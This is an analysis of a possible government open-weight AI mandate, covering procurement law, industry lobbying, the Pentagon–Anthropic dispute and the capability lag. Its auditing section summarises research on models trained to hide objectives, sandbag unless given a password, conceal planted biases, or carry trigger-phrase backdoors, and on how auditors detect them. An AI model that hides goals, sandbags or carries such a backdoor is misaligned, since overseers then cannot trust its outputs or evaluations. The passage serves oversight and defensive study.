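Procurement law generally stops an agency from writing a tender that only one supplier can win. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds the United States, the EU and Switzerland among others, restricts references to a particular trade name, patent, producer or origin. If an agency cannot describe its need without such a reference, it must add words such as "or equivalent". Governments should also, where appropriate, describe performance and function instead of design. The agreement covers only listed bodies and contracts above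 certain values and has an exception for national security. India and China have not joined.

EU law has a similar rule, which the European Court of Justice applied to software in 1995. A Dutch purchasing body had asked for a weather station that used the UNIX operating system and had not added "or equivalent". The court ruled against the Netherlands because the omission could have deterred suppliers with comparable systems from bidding. A tender for "Llama 4" would raise the same problem, but any developer could offer "a model whose weights the agency can download".

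Italy's Constitutional Court accepted this distinction in 2010. The national government had challenged a Piedmont law that required the region to prefer free software and programs whose code the licence holder can inspect. It argued, among other things, that the law distorted competition. The court held that "free software" and "software with inspectable code" describe a legal characteristic of software, not a technology, brand or product. A company that wanted the region's business could release its program under a suitable licence. Brazil's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2015, when it upheld a preference for free software in the state of Rio Grande do Sul.

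In 2011 the French region of Picardy invited companies to bid to install and maintain Lilie, an open-source learning platform it had already obtained for its secondary schools. Two firms with competing products complained that the tender named a particular program. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with the region because the program was free and any company could adapt it, so all could compete for the services. A government could do the same for AI by downloading a model at no charge and asking companies to bid to run it. But if it chose Llama 3.2, it could not claim that every company had equal access to the model, because the licence shuts out the very largest companies.

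These rulings would help defend an open-weight preference, but they concerned ordinary software, whose makers can publish the code and still earn money from support. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training gives up much more by publishing its weights. The Italian and Brazilian courts were also judging preferences, whereas a strict mandate would exclude every closed supplier, including one willing to install its model on the agency's servers and let auditors inspect it. EU law requires tender conditions to be proportionate to what the authority needs, and a judge could reasonably ask why that offer would not meet those needs.

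US law also favors commercial products. Since 1994, Congress has required agencies to find out whether commercial products can meet their needs before paying for something custom-made. Agencies must also state those needs, as far as practicable, in terms of function or performance. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army over a plan to pay for developing a new intelligence data system. A federal court found that the Army had not properly checked whether existing products could meet its needs, and an appeals court agreed in 2018.

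Open weights are compatible with this preference. The government generally treats open-source software as commercial when its licence is available to the public, and would probably treat downloadable models the same way. A conflict would arise if an agency rejected a closed commercial model that met its stated needs, or hired a contractor to build a custom model because no open one was good enough. The agency would then have to show that it needed the weights, which would be easy for a submarine's computer with no internet connection but much harder for a press office that drafts announcements.

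A presidential memorandum cannot override these statutes, but a new act of Congress could. Congress did something similar in 1991, when it required the programming language Ada "where cost effective". That qualification also gave agencies a legal argument for avoiding Ada.

### Who wants what, and who profits

Companies have lobbied for open weights in 2026 without asking for a mandate. More than 230 companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24 that urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They argued that open weights protect customers from being locked into one provider and let outsiders find flaws. They also conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions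 are hard to trace.

One passage in the letter counts against a strict mandate. The signatories want each organisation to match "the right model to the right job" and to keep frontier models for problems that need them. Agencies forbidden to buy closed models could not choose the best model for a job when that model was closed.

The signatories also defended *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, as a normal technique. Several of them build or sell open models, and distillation is a cheap way to improve these. The White House took a harder line in NSPM-11, ordering security agencies to help American companies resist "malicious distillation attacks". The letter distinguishes legitimate distillation from unlawful copying, but the two sides would probably disagree about which is which.

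Each party's position fits its business:

| Party | Position in 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed the letter and opposed GSA's June draft | Sells the chips that run models, whoever makes them |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed the letter | Rent out computers on which customers run open and closed models |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed the letter | Earn mainly from closed models, but also publish open ones |
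| Palantir | Signed the letter and asked GSA to withdraw its rule | Sells platforms that run other companies' models |
| Anthropic | Not among the signatories | Sells closed models |
| Business Software Alliance | Wants to preserve access to open-weight models | Members sell business software and can build on cheap models |

OpenAI and Google could sign the letter because opposing restrictions does not hurt their business. A mandate would bar their main products from government work, so a call for one would probably have split the coalition. Anthropic did not sign, which fits its interest in selling closed models but does not show that it opposes open weights.

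The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association for enterprise software companies, commented on GSA's June draft. On December 2 it urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits across industries, including lower AI costs (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In 2010, however, the International Intellectual Property Alliance, a coalition to which it belonged, complained to the US trade representative about an Indonesian circular that encouraged state bodies to use open-source software. If software companies treated encouragement as a trade barrier then, they would be unlikely to accept a mandate now, at least one that excluded their own closed products.

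## Would open weights let officials and the public oversee government AI better?

The companies that signed Microsoft's letter argued that open weights let outsiders find flaws. Overseeing government AI also requires an agency to check its supplier, which can change the model, limit its use or withdraw it, and requires legislators, courts and the public to check the agency. Holding the weights helps an agency examine a model. It helps less with managing a supplier than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might suggest, and it can make the agency harder to restrain.

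### What an agency can do with the weights

Suppose a tax agency wants to know whether its assistant gives correct advice about inherited houses. If the assistant runs on a remote service, officials can send it 500 test questions and mark the answers. This is *black-box* testing, in which the auditor sees only what goes in and what comes out. An agency that holds the weights can do more:

- It can repeat a test on the same version. In December, an auditor investigating a wrong letter from March can still question the model that wrote it. The agency must also have kept its instructions and settings, and rounding differences between machines may still change a few words.
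- It can test the model on real tax files without sending them to a company.
- It can log every question, answer and setting. A customer of a remote service can log its own questions and answers, but cannot see what the supplier's filters did to them.
- It can study the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to each word.

Auditors have *white-box access* when they can examine a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. One common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to distinguish the model's internal numbers when it answers honestly from those when it answers deceptively. A probe may flag a deceptive answer that reads as honest.

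Running a model on its own machines lets an agency repeat tests, keep test data confidential and keep full logs, and a company can install a closed model there too. White-box access, which lets auditors examine a model's internals, is much harder to get from a company. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors who test models before release generally have only black-box access. The value of open weights for checking a model therefore depends largely on how much auditors gain from examining its internals.

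### How much do auditors gain by looking inside?

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) showed that an audit can uncover something a developer has deliberately hidden. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and then to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the secret, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool helped, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

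The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, to imitate a model that underperforms when evaluators are watching. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave some models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

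A "blue team" of three or four people then had 160 working hours to find the sabotaged models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sabotaged model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. A probe flagged a sabotaged model, but the odd habits also set off probes, so the team could not tell which warnings to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team judged two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

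Training the models was more useful than inspecting them. When the researchers trained a sabotaged model on a single correct answer to a test question, it recovered its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sabotage. But an agency that only wants to know how capable a model is does not need that proof, and anyone with the weights can do this training. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-controlled models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

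Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They took Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 and trained versions of it to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained each version not to describe its behaviour when asked. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train for concealment, which gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time.

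| Extra tool | What it does | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | Pushes the internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |
| Assisted prefilling | Forces the opening words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | Makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | Gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

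In the last three rows, another AI model helped by writing many varied prompts. User sampling, in which the agent makes a model write the user's side of a conversation, exposed a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how it treated them.

White-box tools were less effective. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Honesty steering did the most harm because it made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

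Weights probably add more to an audit than these results suggest, because their benefit goes beyond white-box tools. The three best tools count as black-box, but they need close control over the text that enters the model, and a remote service may not allow it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* treats one of them, making a model continue a half-written user message, as unavailable through ordinary remote access. An agency with the weights can always use all three.

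The success rates may not carry over to a real audit. Today's agents are much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 and may use white-box tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with brief extra training, and a fault that developed gradually during a model's main training might be harder to find.

### What the weights cannot tell an auditor

Nobody can reconstruct a model's training data from its weights. An official who wants to know whether the data included leaked medical records or a foreign state's propaganda therefore has to rely on the developer, and developers usually disclose little.

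A developer, or somebody who tampered with the file, could also train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears. For example, a model that screens grant applications might approve any application containing five particular words. Tests on ordinary inputs miss such a *backdoor*, as *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes, and it can survive safety training. Trying every phrase is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of five-word phrases is:

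50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

An agency that tested a billion phrases a second would need about ten million years.

Access to the weights also lets auditors search for backdoors without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that scans a fine-tuned model's weights and ranks every word or word fragment by how likely it is to belong to a secret phrase. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top candidate was part of the phrase. Khilar fixed the method before building the test cases, which makes the result more convincing. But both models were small, about 200 times smaller than the Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues used. The method also failed on eight models trained with a penalty that hid the phrase from the overall ranking, although the phrase still ranked first in some part of each model.

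A customer of a remote service cannot run such a scan. An agency with the weights has a reasonable chance of catching a careless attacker, but a clean scan does not prove that a model is safe.

### The Pentagon's move off Claude

Claude was the first leading AI model on the US military's classified networks. The Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning, partly through Maven, a data platform run by Palantir. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers accept any lawful use, and Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

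| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei publishes his refusal |
| February 27 | President Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allows six months for the handover |
| March 5 | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| May | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other companies |
| Late August | A federal judge in California rules that the designation was unlawful retaliation |
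| September 10 | A senior Pentagon official says about 90% of the work has moved |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one |
| Early October | The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that the label is normally for foreign adversaries and effectively bars defence contractors from doing business with the company. The courts disagreed partly because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

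The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon missed an end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems. Installing another model was relatively quick, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff had to detach Claude from each system separately, get security approval for its replacement, and rebuild the procedures they had designed around it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

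The dispute is good evidence against relying on one supplier, but only partial evidence for open weights. Anthropic did not cut the military off. Amodei offered to keep Claude available for as long as the Pentagon needed it and to help with the move. In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported a court filing in which the company said it could neither see how the Pentagon used its deployed models nor shut them down. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, the Pentagon already had a closed model that its supplier could not switch off.

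The Pentagon would eventually have had to replace an open-weight model too, with the same approvals and retraining. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said the department's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the number one idea is to get multiple models". The Pentagon has since spread its work across several companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and most of the leading models it now uses are closed.

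Open weights would have helped more with the restrictions. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) found that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Amodei had written that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Both can be true, because the refused tasks may have fallen outside those exceptions. With downloadable weights, the Pentagon could have trained the refusals out without anyone's permission.

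An agency that downloads a model also loses a source of information. A supplier knows things that nobody can read from the weights, such as who had access to them before release and how the model behaved during testing. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would make companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more report on these matters. It would also give them 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights. If the Pentagon downloads a model for free, it has no contract with the developer, so the bill would impose no such duties.

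### When nobody outside can refuse

Anthropic's refusal is also the best argument against an open-weight mandate for the military, the police and the intelligence agencies. Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Until legislators change the law, a supplier's ability to withhold its model is one of the few obstacles to such a project, and an open-weight mandate would remove it.

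Surveillance on that scale used to need thousands of analysts, some of whom might have objected or told a journalist. A model can do most of their reading, and an agency that runs the model itself no longer needs a company's cooperation either. A licence might still forbid the use, as Meta's does for some purposes, but Meta could not know what happened on a classified network.

The public also learns from a supplier's refusal. Americans learned what the Pentagon wanted because Anthropic would not agree to it. The dispute led to lawsuits, a brief from 17 former national security officials and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic on February 27, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. If the Pentagon had been running a downloaded model,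 it would not have needed a company's permission, and the dispute might never have become public.

The opposing view is that elected governments and courts, not companies, should decide what the state may do. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Amodei is unelected, and he accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company could refuse for a bad reason, such as protecting a large foreign customer, as easily as for a good one. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was already illegal.

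Suppliers are also a weak restraint on government in practice. A government can go to whichever company objects least, and in May eight companies agreed to let the Pentagon put their technology to "lawful operational use". The appeals court decided that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic for rejecting a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. If that ruling stands, a company that refuses risks losing more than one contract. The 17 former officials warned that the government could use the same method against any company that falls out of favour.

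Parnell and Amodei disagree about whether current law already prevents what Amodei fears. Parnell's remark does not cover Amodei's example, records that the government buys legally. Congress could settle the question by restricting those purchases or the use of AI to combine the records. These limits would apply whichever model the government used, so they would be better than limits set by suppliers. The Banks–Gillibrand bill concerns the security of AI companies and would not set such limits.

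An open-weight mandate that took effect before such a law would remove a weak check on the state without replacing it. The loss would hardly matter at a tax office, because no supplier is likely to object to questions about inherited houses. It would matter most in agencies with the strongest reasons to want a model that nobody else controls.

### What the public could check

Open weights would make some outside checks on agencies easier. Suppose a journalist suspects that a city's benefits assistant gives worse advice to people who write in broken German. If the city uses an open-weight model, she can download it and run thousands of test letters through it, and a university can repeat her tests on the same version a year later. If the city uses a remote service, she can often test the public version, but the supplier may have changed it by the time anyone checks her results.

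She would still be testing only part of the city's system, because the assistant's answers also depend on the city's instructions, the documents it searches and any fine-tuning the city has done. An open-weight mandate would not by itself make the city publish any of these, and the city might have a good reason to withhold a model fine-tuned on real case files. A claimant who has lost her benefits also needs the reasons for the decision, and a court cannot get them by reading the weights. For this kind of oversight, a duty to publish the system's instructions, test results and logs of contested decisions would probably achieve more than published weights.

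### Who would do the checking?

Probably few agencies have staff who could use white-box access. The blue team in the UK game spent 240 working hours on five models, or less than two weeks' work for four people. Expertise and preparation seem to have mattered more than time. The researchers came from the AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, and they had developed most of their methods before the timed work began. Sheshadri and colleagues had to build and filter their white-box tools over several rounds before an agent could use the output.

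Indirect evidence about agencies supports the same conclusion. Advisers told the Pentagon in 1987 that it lacked proper careers for software specialists. The Internal Revenue Service recently listed the wrong number of its own devices for conversion to a new network protocol. The programme that validates encryption products had about 15 staff for hundreds of products. Agencies with these staffing and inventory problems are unlikely to have people who can interpret a model's internal activity.

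Most officials will never work with the weights directly, and staff who have only a chat window cannot audit a model, whoever holds its weights. In September a US official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, did not let users connect their own programs or build agents. The official said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, though this is one person's estimate and concerns the platform more than the models.

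A central team could test models for many agencies, much as the UK institute already does for the whole government. Open weights suit this arrangement because agencies that download the same file can share one audit, and each can confirm that it has the audited version by checking the file's digital fingerprint. An agency that fine-tunes its copy would need a new audit.

AI agents could also do some of the specialists' work, as one did for Sheshadri and colleagues. But that agent ran on a closed model, and today's strongest models are also closed. A strict open-weight mandate with no exception for testing would bar an agency from using closed models to audit its own open-weight ones.

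## Would an open-weight mandate leave government with weaker models?

In December 2026, an agency restricted to open-weight models would be about three months behind the best closed models if it could use Chinese ones, and about six months behind if it could not. The difference would be hard to notice in most office work but large in long software projects, scientific work and cyber defence.

### How researchers measure the lag

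The *capability lag* is the time open-weight models take to match what the best closed models could already do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measures it by counting back from an open-weight model's release to the first day the public could use a closed model with at least the same score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

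On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. An agency under a mandate would be using open-weight models throughout this cycle, so lags measured on release days understate how far behind it would usually be.

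Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an average instead, using a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025.

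Other studies focused on particular abilities or kinds of test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the maker of the Firefox browser, fitted trends to the length of software task each model can finish. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a version of Epoch's index restricted to cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from after January 2025, used 17 benchmarks and separated the nine public ones from the eight whose questions are private.

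| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall index, on one day | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, on a model from June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
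| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows are the most worrying for a buyer. A model's score on a public test overstates how well it handles anything new if its developer trained it towards the test or the questions leaked into its training data. An agency's own files are more like a private benchmark. These figures are older than the others, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the models of late 2026.

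Raschka notes that closed laboratories may also have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released. That matters for judging who leads the technology, but much less for an agency, which usually can't buy an unreleased model.

Differences in points are a poor guide to the lag. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 3 to 6 points behind the leading closed ones on the firm's Intelligence Index in April. Mozilla reported a three-point gap in September. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind by December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap may have widened, but Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from one version to the next, which is why Raschka used the firm's other measure.

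Predictions that the lag will vanish have done badly so far. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a post on the AI company's blog, half jokingly extended the trend in past gaps on a single index and found that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Extrapolating Mozilla's trends risks the same mistake. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

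### Which models would a Western government have left?

Chinese developers have made most of the best open-weight models. The top three in April 2026 were all Chinese, and the newsletter Understanding AI judged that no open model from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI or the French company Mistral was as good as the top Chinese ones.

Amazon strengthened the American open-weight offering on December 1, 2026 by releasing Ergo, which scored 323 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days before Raschka's comparison. A broad US ban on Chinese models would therefore double the lag, from about three months to about six. A ban on DeepSeek alone, which already applies to the Pentagon, would not double it, because Kimi is made by a different company, Moonshot.

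| Rule on suppliers | Best permitted model | Distance from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 93 days |
| No Chinese models | Ergo (Amazon, US) | 177 days |
| European models only | Probably Mistral Large 4 (France) | Clearly further behind than Ergo on most tests |
| Fully open models only | Few candidates, such as Switzerland's Apertus | Unknown, probably large |

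The bottom row depends on how the rule defines "open". Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Ergo also has limits that its score does not reflect. TrustList's *Ergo launch* (2026), on a software review site, notes that the model reads and writes only text, so a benefits office would need a second model to interpret a scanned form or a photograph of a damaged roof. Officials would also need to check the licence Amazon wrote for Ergo against the mandate's definition.

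The smallest version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold in memory. Mozilla estimates that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. A small town that had to run everything itself would therefore be much further behind than a ministry with a data centre. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that could run on a good consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

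### Scores by kind of work

Amazon (2026) published the most detailed comparison, covering eight open-weight models and five closed ones. Amazon ran many of the tests itself and has a model to promote, but it also reported tests that Ergo lost. The last column gives the highest score of any closed model.

| Kind of work (test) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
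| Coding (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Harder software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 29.3 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 69.9 |
| Very long tasks (Amazon's private test) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 |
| Science (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Office automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 76.4 |
| Professional documents (GDPval-AA) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Professional work, Elo rating (Briefcase-AA) | 1672 | 1615 | 1347 | 1797 |

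The best open-weight model has caught up with closed models on ordinary coding, but on very long tasks the best closed model succeeds more than three times as often as Ergo. Saying that open-weight models are a few months behind on average hides this difference.

The GDPval-AA scores in the table are almost useless for judging the gap, because the test hardly distinguishes weak models from strong ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78.7 on it despite scoring below 5 on every coding test in Amazon's comparison. The newer GDPval-AA v2 separates models better. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, by 92 Elo points on that version.

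An *Elo rating*, borrowed from chess, turns head-to-head comparisons into a score. The chance that the higher-rated model wins a comparison depends on the difference in points:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

On Briefcase-AA, which Artificial Analysis ran independently, the best closed model leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 125 points and Ergo by 182. By this formula, a judge would prefer the closed model's work to Kimi's about 67% of the time and to Ergo's about 74%. An office that used Ergo would often get a slightly worse memo, but about one time in four it would get a better one.

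Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 realistic jobs based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. No model could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The test came before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and before Ergo existed, so it probably makes open-weight models look worse than they are now.

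### What a lag does to the length of a task

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed in half of its attempts. Length is the time a human expert would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to do a two-hour task.

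Suppose the horizon of the best models doubles every *d* months. If the best closed model now has a horizon of *T* hours, then *L* months ago the best model had a horizon of *T* × 2^(−L/d). Open-weight models with a lag of *L* months are at that earlier level today. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four, they manage:

2^(−6/4) ≈ 0.35

or about 35% of the leading length. Mozilla's estimate of 5.5 months for closed models gives a milder result. The table also includes a doubling time of eight months, in case progress on real work is slower than on benchmarks.

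| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 59% | 69% | 77% |
| 6 months (Ergo) | 35% | 47% | 59% |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 21% | 32% | 46% |

If the best closed model had a horizon of 12 hours, about that of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a model six months behind would have a horizon of roughly five and a half hours on the middle estimate. An agency could give it a programming task that takes a person a morning, but not one that takes a day and a half.

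The percentages are rough. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and it considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The calculation also assumes that a model six months behind on a general index is six months behind on long tasks, but Amazon's results suggest that open-weight models trail by more on those tasks. AISI found the same pattern in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on longer ones.

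In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly than forecast. If he is right, the eight-month column is closer to the truth for real work, and a lag hurts agencies less than the standard calculation implies.

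A model can also succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. In METR's tests, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agency that repeats the same kind of task thousands of times can therefore find out in advance whether an open-weight model handles it. If it does, the agency loses little by using that model.

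### Where government would notice

Most government use of AI today is probably for short tasks, such as answering a question about tax law, summarising a consultation response or translating a letter. Mozilla concluded that either an open or a closed model would do for software tasks under eight hours, and Ergo's score of 70 on office automation is close to the best closed score of 76. Bulgaria's tax assistant would gain little from a model that could work alone for two days. A better model can still make fewer mistakes on a short task, so an agency that decides benefit claims should compare error rates on its own cases before assuming the gap is harmless.

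The loss would be greater on long tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as replacing a pensions agency's forty-year-old payment system. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded on fewer than a third of the tasks in FrontierSWE v2, while the best closed model scored about 70. A laboratory at a public health agency would see a similar gap on scientific work. A court service might too, if it wanted a model to search an entire case file at once. On a test that requires finding several facts in a text of a million *tokens* (words or fragments of words), Mozilla reports 89% for the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models are some months old.

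Cyber defence and intelligence differ from other government work because they involve an opponent. A stronger model elsewhere does not make a letter to a taxpayer worse, but a team protecting a power grid has to find weaknesses before attackers do, and no mandate limits which models the attackers use. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably better at hacking than every other open-weight model at the time of its release, but also found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. An agency in this field that had to wait six months for each improvement would be exposed in the meantime.

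The six-month lag matters even if government takes a year to approve new software, because the delays add up. If approval takes a year for either kind of model, an agency using closed models is 12 months behind the leaders, and one limited to Ergo and its successors is 18 months behind.

### Would agencies end up with one or two families?

If the US required open-weight models and broadly banned Chinese ones, most agencies with demanding work would probably choose Ergo today. Apart from Ergo and the two Chinese models, no open-weight model in Amazon's comparison scored above 7.5% on very long tasks. The wider market is concentrated too. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls adoption "brutally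 concentrated" even though far more companies publish open-weight models than sell leading closed ones.

Concentration would matter less if agencies could change models easily, but an agency that has fine-tuned Ergo on its own records would have to repeat the work on any replacement. Hardware can also make switching harder. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easily customers could initially run it elsewhere. Amazon says Ergo works with the most popular software for running open-weight models. Even so, a rule meant to free agencies from suppliers could lead many of them to rent computers from Amazon.

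Agencies would depend even more on developers' willingness to keep publishing model weights. If Amazon published none after Ergo and no other permitted developer replaced it, agencies would be 18 months behind the leading models a year from now. On the middle estimate, their models could then finish tasks about a tenth as long as the leading models could, down from about half today.

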